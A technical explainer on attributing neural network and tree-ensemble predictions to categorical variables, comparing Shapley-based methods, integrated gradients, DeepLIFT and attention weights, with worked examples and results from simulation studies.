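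Their experiments show how much a variable's coding can change its apparent importance. Merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero in a model of public health coverage. Part of that drop may come from summing over the race columns, because merging categories also leaves fewer of them.

Grouping the columns wouldn't fix every problem of this kind. In another experiment, Hwang and colleagues kept the model fixed and replaced each age with the median of its age range before computing the explanation. For one person, the size of age's share dropped from 0.99 to 0.37, and age fell from first to fifth place. Age was a single column throughout, so the change came from giving the model less precise information. Anyone checking an explanation therefore also needs to know what happened to the data before the model received it.

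### One player per variable

The simplest remedy is to treat all the columns of a variable as one player, which removes the need to add up Shapley values across embedding entries. For a network with embeddings, this means explaining the function that takes the original table as input, so that when the store is left out of a coalition, it is replaced with another whole store.

Grouping also greatly reduces the computation, because each additional player doubles the number of sets to evaluate. The seven Rossmann variables form 2⁷ = 128 sets, while the 41 embedding entries form 2⁴¹, or about 2.2 trillion.

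*Explaining predictive models with mixed features using Shapley values* (2020) reports how one-hot encoding increased computation in simulations with categorical variables. Methods that needed one-hot columns became computationally impractical with more than four variables. The paper's own method estimates the missing variables from the known ones using decision trees, which accept categories directly. Even the fastest one-hot method took two to five times as long as this one.

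If someone wants a share for each column as well, the Owen value provides one. It averages only over orders in which the columns of a group join one directly after another. In the example with a gain of 12, this leaves four of the six orders:

- X, first column, second column
- X, second column, first column
- first column, second column, X
- second column, first column, X

X comes last in two of the four orderings and gets 6. Each column of Z comes last in one and gets 3. Filom and colleagues prove that the marginal Owen values of a variable's one-hot columns add up to the variable's marginal Shapley value. They say it is a common misconception that the columns' ordinary Shapley values do too. They also note that it isn't feasible to recover a variable's Shapley value in a similar way from the more complex encodings built into CatBoost.

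The Owen value is useful when the columns are individually meaningful. There is little reason to divide a store's share among its embedding entries, because they have no meaning by themselves.

Neither remedy determines how to divide credit between different variables that are linked. If store and state are separate players, the marginal shares in networks A, B and C still differ as much as before. Grouping them into one player gives that player a share of 3 for store 1 in every network, for both marginal and conditional values.

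### Exact values for trees, approximations for networks

TreeSHAP, introduced by Lundberg and colleagues, computes Shapley values for tree ensembles without evaluating every subset of variables. An ensemble's prediction is a sum over trees, so each variable's Shapley value is the sum of its Shapley values in the individual trees. Within a tree, whether an input reaches a leaf depends only on the variables on the path to that leaf, so the algorithm can compute each leaf's contribution separately.

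The original version of TreeSHAP takes a number of steps proportional to trees × leaves × depth². For 300 trees with 256 leaves each and a depth of eight, that product is about five million per explained row. A later version computes marginal Shapley values by filling in the missing features from background rows. Its step count depends on the number of background rows instead of depth², so 1,000 background rows bring the product to about 77 million.

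Filom and colleagues found that individual trees often use few of a model's variables. In a CatBoost model of superconducting materials with 81 variables and 300 trees, each tree used an average of 7.5 different variables, and each variable appeared in an average of about 28 trees. A variable that doesn't appear in a tree gets a marginal share of zero from it, so the game for each tree needs at most eight players.

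They used this to calculate the marginal shares for every leaf in advance, with the whole training set as background. This took 20 seconds on a single thread, after which explaining 100 rows took 0.03 seconds. The method depends on CatBoost's trees applying the same split at every node of a level.

Networks with dense layers don't have this shortcut, since every unit in the first layer uses all the variables. For the Rossmann network, an analyst can still evaluate all 128 sets of variables. With 100 background rows, that takes at most 12,800 forecasts per explained row. A network with fifty variables would have more than a quadrillion sets, so software has to approximate.

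One approach is to draw random orders, add the variables one at a time and average the changes in the forecast. KernelSHAP draws random sets instead. It fits a linear regression that predicts v(S) from a list of 0s and 1s marking which variables are in S, and gives a set of s variables the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. The regression must match v exactly for the empty set and the full set. With these weights, its coefficients equal the Shapley values if all sets are included, and approximate them otherwise.

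KernelSHAP works for any model, and Amoukou and colleagues note that most implementations use marginal values. DeepSHAP is designed for neural networks and gives up some accuracy for speed by passing differences from a baseline through the layers.

### Two trees with the same forecasts

The original TreeSHAP, called path-dependent, was meant to estimate conditional values without background data. At a split on a missing variable, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that went that way. Filom and colleagues show that its results depend on how a tree is built as well as on what the tree predicts.

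Their example has two variables, X₁ and X₂, that lie between −1 and 1. The forecast is 2.03 if X₂ is negative, 1 if only X₁ is negative, and 2 if both are positive. Two trees make these same forecasts, one splitting on X₂ first and the other on X₁ first. The first splits leave nearly the same variance (0.160 and 0.158), so training could plausibly produce either tree.

In the 27% of rows where only X₁ is negative, the forecast is 0.74 below the average. Putting the paper's numbers into the formulas gives the following shares. The conditional line assumes that only the signs of the variables matter.

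| Method | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on X₂ first | −0.49 | −0.25 |
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on X₁ first | −0.29 | −0.45 |
| Marginal, either tree | −0.40 | −0.35 |
| Conditional, either tree | −0.38 | −0.36 |

The variable with the larger share changes from one tree to the other, and the share of X₂ is about 80% larger in the second tree. This happens because the method mixes the marginal and conditional definitions. If the first split is on a missing variable, the weights come from all training rows, as in the marginal calculation. If the first split is on a known variable, the rows below it already match that variable, so the weights at the next split are conditional. The order of the splits therefore determines which definition applies to each variable.

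Filom and colleagues chose the numbers to produce a reversal, so the example doesn't show how often one occurs in practice. Amoukou and colleagues measured the typical error in a simulation. They trained a forest on 10,000 rows with five variables, where each pair had a correlation of 0.7. They then compared path-dependent TreeSHAP with the correct conditional values on 1,000 new rows. The relative errors of the five shares added up to 3.31 on average, or about 66% per variable. When the variables were independent, TreeSHAP performed well.

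Their own method, which estimates the conditional probabilities from the rows in each leaf, reduced the total to 0.90. It took about 64 seconds to explain 1,000 rows of census data, compared with about three for TreeSHAP.

Recent releases of TreeSHAP use marginal values by default, which depend only on the forecasts and so are the same for both trees in the example. Filom and colleagues point out that these values are still estimates, and their accuracy depends on the number of background rows. The documentation recommends between 100 and 1,000 rows. The squared error typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rows, so using ten times as many cuts a typical error to about a third.

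## Integrated gradients on word embeddings

Exact Shapley values are practical to compute for the seven Rossmann variables, which have only 128 subsets, but a 25-word sentence has about 34 million. A neural network that classifies text treats each position in a sentence as a categorical variable whose categories are words. All the positions share one embedding table, with a row for each word in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Most research on attribution through embeddings has used text models like these, and much of it concerns integrated gradients, which scores all the words in a sentence at once from a few dozen or a few hundred gradients.

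### From the gradient to integrated gradients

A gradient can only be computed for an input that can change by a small amount. Word 523 in the vocabulary can't become word 523.01, and word 524 may be unrelated to it, so no gradient exists with respect to a word's index. The word's vector can change by a small amount, so gradients are taken with respect to the vector. Training already computes the gradient of the error with respect to these vectors to update the embedding table. Attribution methods compute the gradient of the prediction instead.

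The simplest such method, gradient times input, multiplies each embedding entry by its gradient. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) compares this to how analysts of linear models multiply each coefficient by the value of its variable. The method fails when the output stops responding to the input.

Suppose a small classifier reads the review "good film". The vector for "good" is (2, 1), the vector for "film" is (1, 2), and the weights are 3 and −1 for both words. "Good" then contributes 5 and "film" contributes 1, a total of 6. The classifier's positive score equals the total up to a cap of 3, which one ReLU unit can produce:

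score = 3 − ReLU(3 − total)

At a total of 6, a small change to either word's vector leaves the score at 3. Every gradient is therefore zero, so gradient times input gives both words an attribution of zero, even though this review scores 3 and an empty review would score 0.

Integrated gradients avoids this by collecting gradients along the whole way from a baseline to the actual input:

attribution(i) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ gᵢ(b + α(x − b)) dα

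Here x holds all the embedding entries of the sentence and b holds those of the baseline. The function gᵢ is the gradient of the score with respect to entry i, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The integral is the average gradient along the straight line from b to x.

With zero vectors as the baseline, the total at any point on the line is 6α. The score rises until α reaches 0.5 and then stays flat, so the gradient is (3, −1) on the first half of the line and zero on the second. The average gradient is (1.5, −0.5), which gives the following scores.

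| Word | Vector | First entry's score | Second entry's score | Word's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 2, 1 | 3.0 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| film | 1, 2 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The word scores add up to 3, the difference between the classifier's outputs for the review and the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds because adding up a function's rate of change along a path gives the total change.

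Completeness also provides a check on the calculation, because software approximates the integral with an average over a finite number of points. In the example, five equally spaced points give scores that add up to only 2.4, and 25 points give 2.88. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to compare the sum with the difference in output and add points if the two don't match.

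The Shapley values in this example are also 2.5 and 0.5, but the two methods can disagree because they change the inputs differently. Shapley values add the inputs one at a time and average over the orders, while integrated gradients moves all the inputs together from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the first input, because it stays the smaller one as both increase. Shapley values assign half to each input, because the output rises only once both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

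### One score per word

Scores of single entries are meaningless, as are single entries of a store embedding, because a change of coordinates alters them without changing any prediction. The next table applies the mixing matrix from the Rossmann example, which replaces each first entry with the sum of both entries and changes the weights to 3 and −4. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entry scores.

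| Word | Version | Entry scores | Sum | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | original | 3.0, −0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| film | original | 1.5, −1.0 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| good | mixed | 4.5, −2.0 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| film | mixed | 4.5, −4.0 | 0.5 | 6.0 |

The sums are the same in both versions. "Good" has the largest norm in the original and "film" has the largest in the mixed version, although the two classifiers agree on every review. Norms also don't show whether a word raised or lowered the score, and they don't add up to the change in output.

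Some researchers deliberately use a norm to measure sensitivity, which can differ a lot from contribution. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) scores each word in a language model's input by the norm of a gradient. It proves that this norm measures the largest change in the output that a tiny nudge of fixed length to the word's vector could cause. Without the cap, "good" and "film" would have the same gradient and so the same norm, 3.2, while contributing 5 and 1.

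Sensitivity can still rank words well. Liu and colleagues deleted tokens, the words or word pieces that a language model reads, and checked which scores best predicted the effect. Two versions of their norm beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and data set. But *GrAInS* (2025) reports that integrated gradients was the most reliable of the gradient methods it compared on language models. The choice of method matters more for measuring how much each word contributed than for picking out a few influential words.

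Rescaling the scores after summing does less harm. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) sums the entries of each word and divides by a norm, which keeps the signs but loses completeness. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) takes the absolute value of each word's sum and reports its share of the total, which also loses the sign.

Adding integrated gradients scores is convenient when a model splits words into pieces. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, studied a network based on the RoBERTa language model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, the pursuit of goals. The network reads "unmotivated" as three pieces, so they added the three scores. In "not lazy", most of the score fell on "not", so they also added the scores of words that belong together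 grammatically.

They then set a word's score to zero if its sign was opposite to that of the text's overall rating. This makes the highlighted text easier to read, but it hides the evidence against the rating. Three psychologists judged the method's output for 178 texts and found that it usually marked the right passages, but also marked wrong ones in about a fifth of the texts. One psychologist agreed only weakly with the other two, so this fraction is approximate.

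### DeepLIFT, expected gradients and DeepSHAP

DeepLIFT replaces the integral with a single step. For each unit, it divides the change in the unit's output from the baseline to the actual input by the change in the unit's input, then multiplies these ratios back through the layers. In the example, the total changes by 6 and the score by 3, so the ratio is 0.5, and DeepLIFT gives the same 2.5 and 0.5 as integrated gradients. With more layers, the two methods can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues show that, unlike gradients, these ratios don't multiply together correctly from layer to layer, so two networks with identical outputs can get different DeepLIFT scores.

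*FRInGe* (2026) describes expected gradients as averaging integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from the data, which makes the result depend less on any one baseline. GradientSHAP is a fast estimate of the same average. DeepSHAP similarly averages DeepLIFT attributions over many baselines.

DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP are about ten times faster than integrated gradients. Aghababaei and colleagues measured roughly 0.05 seconds per short text for each, against 0.45 seconds for integrated gradients with 300 points. But DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP came last in all four collections of texts on two common tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when the highest-scoring words are removed, so a larger change is better. Sufficiency measures how much it changes when only those words are kept, so a smaller change is better.

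An earlier comparison supports the result for DeepLIFT but only partly for GradientSHAP. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, tested three language models on three sets of film reviews. DeepLIFT had the lowest comprehensiveness in all nine combinations, lower even than gradient times input. GradientSHAP beat integrated gradients in three of the nine.

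Both tests delete words, which produces sentences unlike those the model learned from, just as shuffling states puts stores in impossible places. The output may then drop because the input is strange rather than because the deleted part mattered, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out for images.

Attribution methods can be tested on a task where the correct answer is known. In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) trained a network to read a list of digits and decide whether, for example, it contains more 8s than 1s. The network was right more than 99% of the time. Its first layer separated the two digits being compared from the rest, so the layer that did the counting had to use every 8 and every 1 equally. De Cao and colleagues compared each method's scores for the first layer's outputs with this pattern. On a measure that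 runs from 0 for a perfect match to 0.69, integrated gradients scored 0.27, the same as an exhaustive search for inputs to delete. Their own method, which learns what to hide, scored 0.00. Integrated gradients therefore missed a simple pattern, although the test covers only one small network and was designed to show off their method.

### Points that belong to no word

The vector halfway between the zero baseline and the embedding of "good" is (1, 0.5), which is not the embedding of any word. The network was never trained on this vector, so its gradient there is an extrapolation.

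Sanyal and Ren replace the straight line with a path that stays closer to real words. Their method, discretized integrated gradients, works backwards from the word to the baseline:

1. Find the word's nearest neighbours in the embedding table and choose one as an anchor.
2. Look for entries of the anchor that don't lie between the word's entry and the baseline's entry, and move them into that range. The result is the next point on the path.
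3. Repeat from the anchor until the path has enough points.
4. At each point, multiply the gradient by the step to the next point, and add up the products.

Suppose "good" has the vector (2, 1), its anchor word "nice" has the vector (1.5, 1.2), the baseline is zero, and the path has ten steps. The first entry of "nice", 1.5, lies between 0 and 2, so the method keeps it. The second, 1.2, lies outside the range from 0 to 1, so the method replaces it with 0.9, one step from the entry for "good" towards the baseline. The path therefore goes through (1.5, 0.9), which is close to the vector for "nice" but not equal to it.

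This adjustment keeps the points from landing on actual words. On short film reviews, the average distance from a path point to the nearest word fell by about a third, from 0.34 to 0.23 for the model DistilBERT and from 0.67 to 0.44 for RoBERTa.

Sanyal and Ren report that their method beat the older ones in eight of the nine combinations of model and data. The exception was RoBERTa on long reviews, and RoBERTa's comprehensiveness score hardly changed on the other two data sets either. For this reason, Aghababaei and colleagues, who worked with RoBERTa, left the method out of their comparison.

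It is also unclear whether staying close to real words explains the gains. When Sanyal and Ren chose the anchors at random from the whole vocabulary, DistilBERT's result on long reviews still improved by about 90% as much as with their best search. The correlation between a path's distance from real words and its test result averaged only 0.32 and ranged from −0.68 to 1.00 across the nine combinations. People who ranked the explanations of 100 sentences preferred the new method, but De Cao and colleagues argue that people can judge only whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it matches what the network did.

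Curved paths also make completeness harder to achieve. Adding points along a straight line brings the sum closer to the correct value, but in the discretized method it changes the path, and the error grew. Sanyal and Ren cut the error for one model from 4.9% to 1.9% by repeatedly inserting midpoints between neighbouring points. Sinha Roy and Kundu tested the same method more widely and found median errors between 30% and 110%.

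Their own version marks equally spaced points on the straight line, then looks for a real word near each one. Its median errors were between 15% and 31%, which is better but still far above 5%. It also did better in almost every comparison on the removal tests. However, they also changed the baseline, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the path.

### What the baseline stands for

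As with the store embeddings, adding (1, 0) to every vector in the table and lowering the unit's constant by 3 does not change any prediction. But with a zero baseline and no cap, integrated gradients gives "good" a score of 8 instead of 5, because the word's vector has moved from (2, 1) to (3, 1).

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then shifted the values to run from −1 to 0 and adjusted the network's bias terms to compensate. The original and adjusted networks made identical predictions and had identical gradients, but gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline highlighted different pixels in each. With a black image as the baseline, integrated gradients highlighted the same pixels in both, because black is the lowest value in the data and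 moved with the shift. When they added a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, the highlighted pixels differed even with the black baseline.

A baseline taken from the embedding table moves with any such shift. Suppose the table has a row for a mask token, a stand-in for a hidden word, with the vector (1, 1). "Good" differs from it by (1, 0) both before and after the shift, so its score stays at 3. The average of all the vectors in the table also moves with the shift, so using it as the baseline keeps the score unchanged too. A consistent score doesn't guarantee that the baseline represents a missing word.

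Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zero vector as the baseline for text because training tends to leave unimportant words with small vectors, although they acknowledge that it isn't a valid input. De Cao and colleagues object that treating zero as "no information" assumes a lot about the geometry of the embeddings, and they learn a baseline vector instead. The objection seems even stronger for tables, where a shop with few rows may have a small vector only because training rarely moved it from a small starting value.

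A good baseline should also produce an output near zero, so that the scores account for the whole prediction. Sinha Roy and Kundu compared the outputs for texts made entirely of mask tokens with those for texts made entirely of padding tokens, which extend short texts to a fixed length.

| Text made of | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask tokens | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
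| Padding tokens | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

The mask token is clearly a better baseline than the padding token from 25 tokens on, and neither works for a single token. Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest that training may have changed the padding vector, whereas the mask token has replaced all kinds of words. A good baseline needs more than an output near zero. Sundararajan and colleagues note that someone can alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that it scores zero for "elephant", but it would still be a bad baseline because it is full of other content.

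Aghababaei and colleagues added the zero vector and the average vector to the comparison and reached a different conclusion. They used 300 points and left the markers for the start and end of a text unchanged, so that these would score zero.

| Baseline | Removal tests | Output at the baseline | Error in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | among the best | lowest at most text lengths | second lowest |
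| Mask token | worst, by a small margin | steady, but higher than for zero | lowest |
| Padding token | among the best | high for long texts | high |
| Average vector | among the best | highest for long texts | high |

They chose the zero vector. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Sinha Roy and Kundu's table leaves out the zero vector, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Mask tokens may also represent missing words less well than their name suggests, because BERT and RoBERTa learn to fill in hidden words with only about 15% of the words hidden at a time, and a text made entirely of mask tokens is unlike anything in their training.

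The language model Steerling-8B was trained on texts in which a mask token hid any share of the words, from none to all. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that this token therefore represents "no information at this position", and they use it as the baseline for integrated gradients. Ordinary language models, which learn to predict the next word, have no such token, and their training never teaches them to treat zero vectors or padding as missing information.

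Masking words during training gives integrated gradients a better baseline, the mask token, than any chosen after training, but it doesn't solve the problem with the path. Madsen and colleagues describe the line from the mask token to the word as passing through states the model was trained on, but in training each word was either fully hidden or fully shown. The points in between are still vectors that don't correspond to any word.

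Replacing one word at a time with the mask token and measuring the change in output would avoid these points, but the changes don't add up to the total. In the "good film" example, with zero vectors standing in for missing words, removing "good" lowers the score from 3 to 1, and removing "film" doesn't lower it at all. The changes sum to 2 instead of 3, and "film" seems useless because "good" alone reaches the cap.

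### An "unknown" category for tables

The same training method works for tabular data. The modeler adds an "unknown" embedding for each categorical variable and, during training, replaces that variable's value with "unknown" in a random share of the data rows. The network then sometimes has to forecast sales without knowing the store, the state or both.

In the four-store example, a network trained to minimise the squared error would learn to forecast 11 for an unknown store in Bavaria, and 9 when both store and state are unknown. These are the averages used to compute conditional Shapley values, so there is no need for a separate model to fill in the missing variables.

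For the Rossmann network, this would take 128 forecasts per explained row, compared with up to 12,800 when 100 background rows fill the gaps. However, the network must also learn to forecast from incomplete rows, which may make its ordinary forecasts slightly worse. The shares also describe the information in the variables more than how the network uses them. For example, a network that could otherwise ignore the state whenever it knows the store must learn the state's effect for rows where the store is missing.

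An "unknown" embedding row is a useful baseline only if training updates it. *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinical data pipeline that reserves such a row for categories that first appear after training. No training example contains these categories, so the row's vector stays close to its random starting values. Using it as a baseline would compare each category with noise.

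### Attention instead of gradients

Lotfian Delouee and colleagues don't use gradients for categories because they regard gradient attribution as "undefined for categorical inputs". Their pipeline trains a transformer that turns every variable of a patient record into a vector and then combines the vectors. The pipeline searches the combined representation for decision rules and translates them back into the original variables, which requires ranking those variables.

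For numeric variables, the method multiplies the size of the gradient by the size of the value. It also scores every variable by its attention weight, which is the weight its vector gets when the network averages the variables' vectors into a summary of the patient. The method scales each set of scores to add up to one, then averages the two sets. A small decision tree built from the five highest-ranked variables becomes the translated rule.

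The translated rules beat rules mined directly from the original variables in five of six data sets, by up to 0.23 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. These results provide little evidence of how well attention ranks categories. The paper checks whether the ranking is stable on a diabetes data set whose eight variables are all numeric.

Attention weights are a doubtful substitute for attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that attention is only one of several routes by which an input can affect the output. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues also consider attention insufficient by itself, so they combine it with gradients, but categorical variables get no gradient score. The numeric scores are also incomplete because the pipeline rescales each numeric variable to an average of zero. A patient with an average glucose level therefore gets a glucose score of zero, however much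 the network relies on glucose.

This network looks up a vector for each category and updates those vectors in training, so it has a gradient for the categories. Integrated gradients could use each variable's average vector as the baseline and sum the attributions over the vector's entries to get one score per variable. The numeric variables also have vectors, so the same calculation could be applied to them, and all the scores would be in units of the prediction. A poor baseline would distort the scores, as it does in models that predict ad clicks.

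## Simulated tables with known effects: which network attributions recover them

Koenen and Wright generated tables from a formula, trained neural networks on them, and checked each attribution method's scores against the true effect of every variable in every row.

### Twelve categorical variables

Their categorical tables have 12 variables, all independent of one another, and the outcome is

y = β₀ + β₁ g(x₁) + … + β₁₂ g(x₁₂) + noise

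The function g assigns each variable's categories equally spaced effects from −1 to 1, so a variable with four categories has the effects −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1. The 12 variables share the same coefficient β, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. One version of the simulation has 4 categories per variable and another has 12.

Koenen and Wright tried label, one-hot, dummy and binary coding. Binary coding writes each category's number in base two and gives each digit a column, so 12 categories need four columns. Koenen and Wright ran every setting 200 times, each time training a network with hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 units. When a coding turned one variable into several columns, they added the columns' scores.

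For each variable, they then calculated the correlation between a method's scores and the true effects across 1,000 test rows. A high correlation means that the scores rise and fall with the effect, even if their sizes are wrong. For example, scores that always equal three times the true effect plus 5 have a correlation of 1.

The networks themselves were far from perfect, as their average R² on test data shows.

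| Categories per variable | Label | One-hot | Dummy | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

If the coefficients are 1, a perfect model would reach 0.87 with four categories and 0.83 with 12. The simulation compares scores with the formula that generated the data, not with the network, so a method that describes the network faithfully still loses points for whatever the network failed to learn. Comparing methods within one coding is still fair because they all explain the same networks, but comparing codings is riskier.

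### Recovering the effect in each row

Plain gradients correlated poorly with the true effects for every type of variable. The correlation varied a lot between networks and was sometimes negative for categorical variables.

A linear model shows why. Suppose it has learned the four effects perfectly through dummy columns, with category A as the reference.

| Category | True effect | Weight | Sum of the gradients | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients, mean baseline |
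|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.00 | none | 4 | 0 | −1.00 |
| B | −0.33 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| C | 0.33 | 1.33 | 4 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| D | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The gradient of each column is its weight, so the summed gradient is 4 in every row and contains no information about the row's effect. Gradient times input and integrated gradients both follow the effect exactly and differ only by a constant. In a network with ReLU units, the gradients change from row to row but need not follow the effect.

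Methods that use each column's average as the baseline had consistently high correlations in the simulation, as did the Shapley-type methods DeepSHAP and expected gradients. Gradient times input did nearly as well for categorical variables under the usual column codings, but much worse for numerical variables with non-linear effects.

Methods with a zero baseline recovered the known effects less well under label coding, because the trained networks weren't exactly additive and zero isn't a neutral value for a column of category numbers. In an exactly additive network, changing the baseline would shift all of a variable's scores by the same amount, which wouldn't affect the correlation. Using column averages as the baseline instead mostly fixed the problem.

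Yes/no variables have a related problem. *InstaSHAP* (2025) points out that a categorical variable seems to have no effect when its baseline equals its actual value, because replacing one with the other changes nothing. This happens to a 0/1 column with a zero baseline in every row where the value is 0. In another simulation, Koenen and Wright set the coefficients to 0.1, 0.4 or 1. Gradient times input correlated negatively with the true effects of yes/no variables whose coefficient was 0.1, and using one-hot columns for categories corrected this. Shapley-type methods recovered the weak and medium effects best.

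### Telling active variables from inactive ones

Some analysts only want to know which variables affect the outcome. To test attribution methods on this task, Koenen and Wright simulated 20 variables, half of which affected the outcome, and repeated the experiment 500 times for each training set size. In each test row, they labelled the ten variables with the largest absolute scores as active. They measured success with the F1 score, which here equals the share of those ten that really affect the outcome, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

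Plain gradients were the worst method for recovering effects, but they separated active from inactive variables almost perfectly when the variables were categorical or had linear effects, even with little training data. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with a single mean baseline recovered the effects well but were noticeably worse at separating active from inactive variables.

The table above explains most of this reversal. In a row with category B, integrated gradients gives the variable a score of −0.33, which is correct because B is close to the average. But if the network has learned a spurious effect of 0.4 for an inactive variable, the inactive variable ranks higher in that row. The summed gradient is 4 in every row, so an active variable always stands out. The simulation tests each row separately for which variables are active, but that is a fact about the whole table, and a row's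 contributions are not meant to reveal it. Averaging the absolute scores over rows removes much of the problem, since the active variable's average is 0.67.

However, the gradient's success may depend on how the categories are coded. With one-hot columns and weights of −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1, the gradients of an active variable would sum to zero, so summing their absolute values would be safer.

DeepSHAP and expected gradients were the most reliable methods overall. They did well on both tasks and, with enough data, beat plain gradients for non-linear effects. This may be because they compare each row with many real rows, whereas a single mean baseline sets each of the four one-hot columns to 0.25, which no real row has.

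### Disagreement between the methods

Attribution methods applied to the same prediction often rank different variables as the most important, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Koenen and Wright reproduced it with a network trained on the COMPAS records to predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend within two years. The methods ranked variables differently within rows, but their scores for any one variable correlated strongly with one another across rows, except for those from plain gradients.

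Most of the disagreement reportedly comes from different baselines, which shift a variable's scores up or down and so reorder the variables within a row. This explanation is convincing for additive data, but it doesn't help someone who needs to explain one loan decision, because that person sees only one row and its ranking.

Disagreement can also come from how true importance is defined. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, trained a network on three numerical variables ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They defined a variable's true importance as the change in the network's output when the variable drops by one step. On a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match, the gradient scored 0.98, integrated gradients 0.64, DeepLIFT 0.64 and KernelSHAP 0.60.

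This reverses the ranking from the effect-recovery simulation. It follows almost directly from the definition, because the change over a tiny step is nearly the gradient. Take the function 0.5a + 0.25b at a = 0.1 and b = 1. Lowering each variable by 0.01 changes the output by 0.005 for a and 0.0025 for b, so a is twice as important. Measured from zero, a contributes 0.05 and b contributes 0.25, so b is five times as important. Koenen and Wright had already objected to an earlier benchmark by Guidotti, arguing that gradients are the wrong standard for methods that divide up a prediction. The definition also doesn't apply to a store or a state, which has no next level down.

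### Interactions

The additive formula leaves out interactions, which are the hardest effects to attribute. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) includes them in one of three simulated tasks, each with 5,000 rows, 20 numerical variables and three classes. In the interaction task, the score for one class is x₀x₁ + x₂, and 14 variables are noise, compared with 15 in the linear task.

The method under test, AGOP-IxG, is a variant of gradient times input. It finds the directions in which the network's gradients are consistently large across the training rows and removes the rest of each gradient as noise. The comparison also includes LIME, which fits a small linear model around each row. The table shows each method's rank correlation with the true importances and the share of its total score that it gave to noise variables.

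| Method | Rank correlation, linear | Rank correlation, interactions | Noise share, linear | Noise share, interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.54 |

Interactions made every method worse. DeepSHAP gave half of its total score to variables with no effect. If it had spread the scores evenly over all 20 variables, those with no effect would have received 70%.

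The design makes the methods look worse than they are. The networks reached 100% accuracy on training labels that contained random errors, which suggests they had memorised noise, and in the interaction task they were right on only 84% of new rows. Some of the score on noise variables may therefore describe the network accurately. Katakam left out misclassified rows for a similar reason, but a network can also use noise variables in rows it classifies correctly.

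The true attributions for interactions also follow a convention, which multiplies each variable by the gradient of the true formula with respect to that variable. If x₀ = 2, x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 6, all three variables get 6. The Shapley value splits the product x₀x₁ between its two variables, so the attributions are 3, 3 and 6. This difference lowered DeepSHAP's score, but it still beat the two standard gradient methods.

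On real data, the gaps between the five methods almost disappeared. Katakam used each method to rank the columns of a US census table and a credit card table, replaced the top-ranked columns with their averages, retrained the network, and measured how fast accuracy fell. AGOP-IxG came last on the census data. The census table had 104 columns after one-hot coding, and the ranking treated each category as a separate input, so the test does not show which method ranks whole variables best.

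### Attention in tabular transformers

Neither simulation covers transformers, whose attention weights look like a ready-made importance score. The best-known test of these weights for tables, in *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data* (Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues, 2021), used data in which the true importance of each variable was unknown. The paper introduced the FT-Transformer, which Lotfian Delouee and colleagues later used for their patient records. Gorishniy and colleagues measured a variable's importance by averaging the attention to it from the network's summary vector over all layers and rows.

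One study judged attention scores and integrated gradients by how well each ranking matched permutation importance. On California housing prices, the rank correlation was 0.81 for attention and 0.84 for integrated gradients. The study concluded that attention performs about as well and takes far less compute, since it needs only one pass through the network.

The test's weak point is its benchmark, shuffling, which can itself misrank linked variables. A method that avoids this error would score lower for disagreeing with the benchmark. The eight data sets also contained no categorical variables, so the test does not directly support the clinical pipeline of Lotfian Delouee and colleagues, which scores its categories by attention alone.

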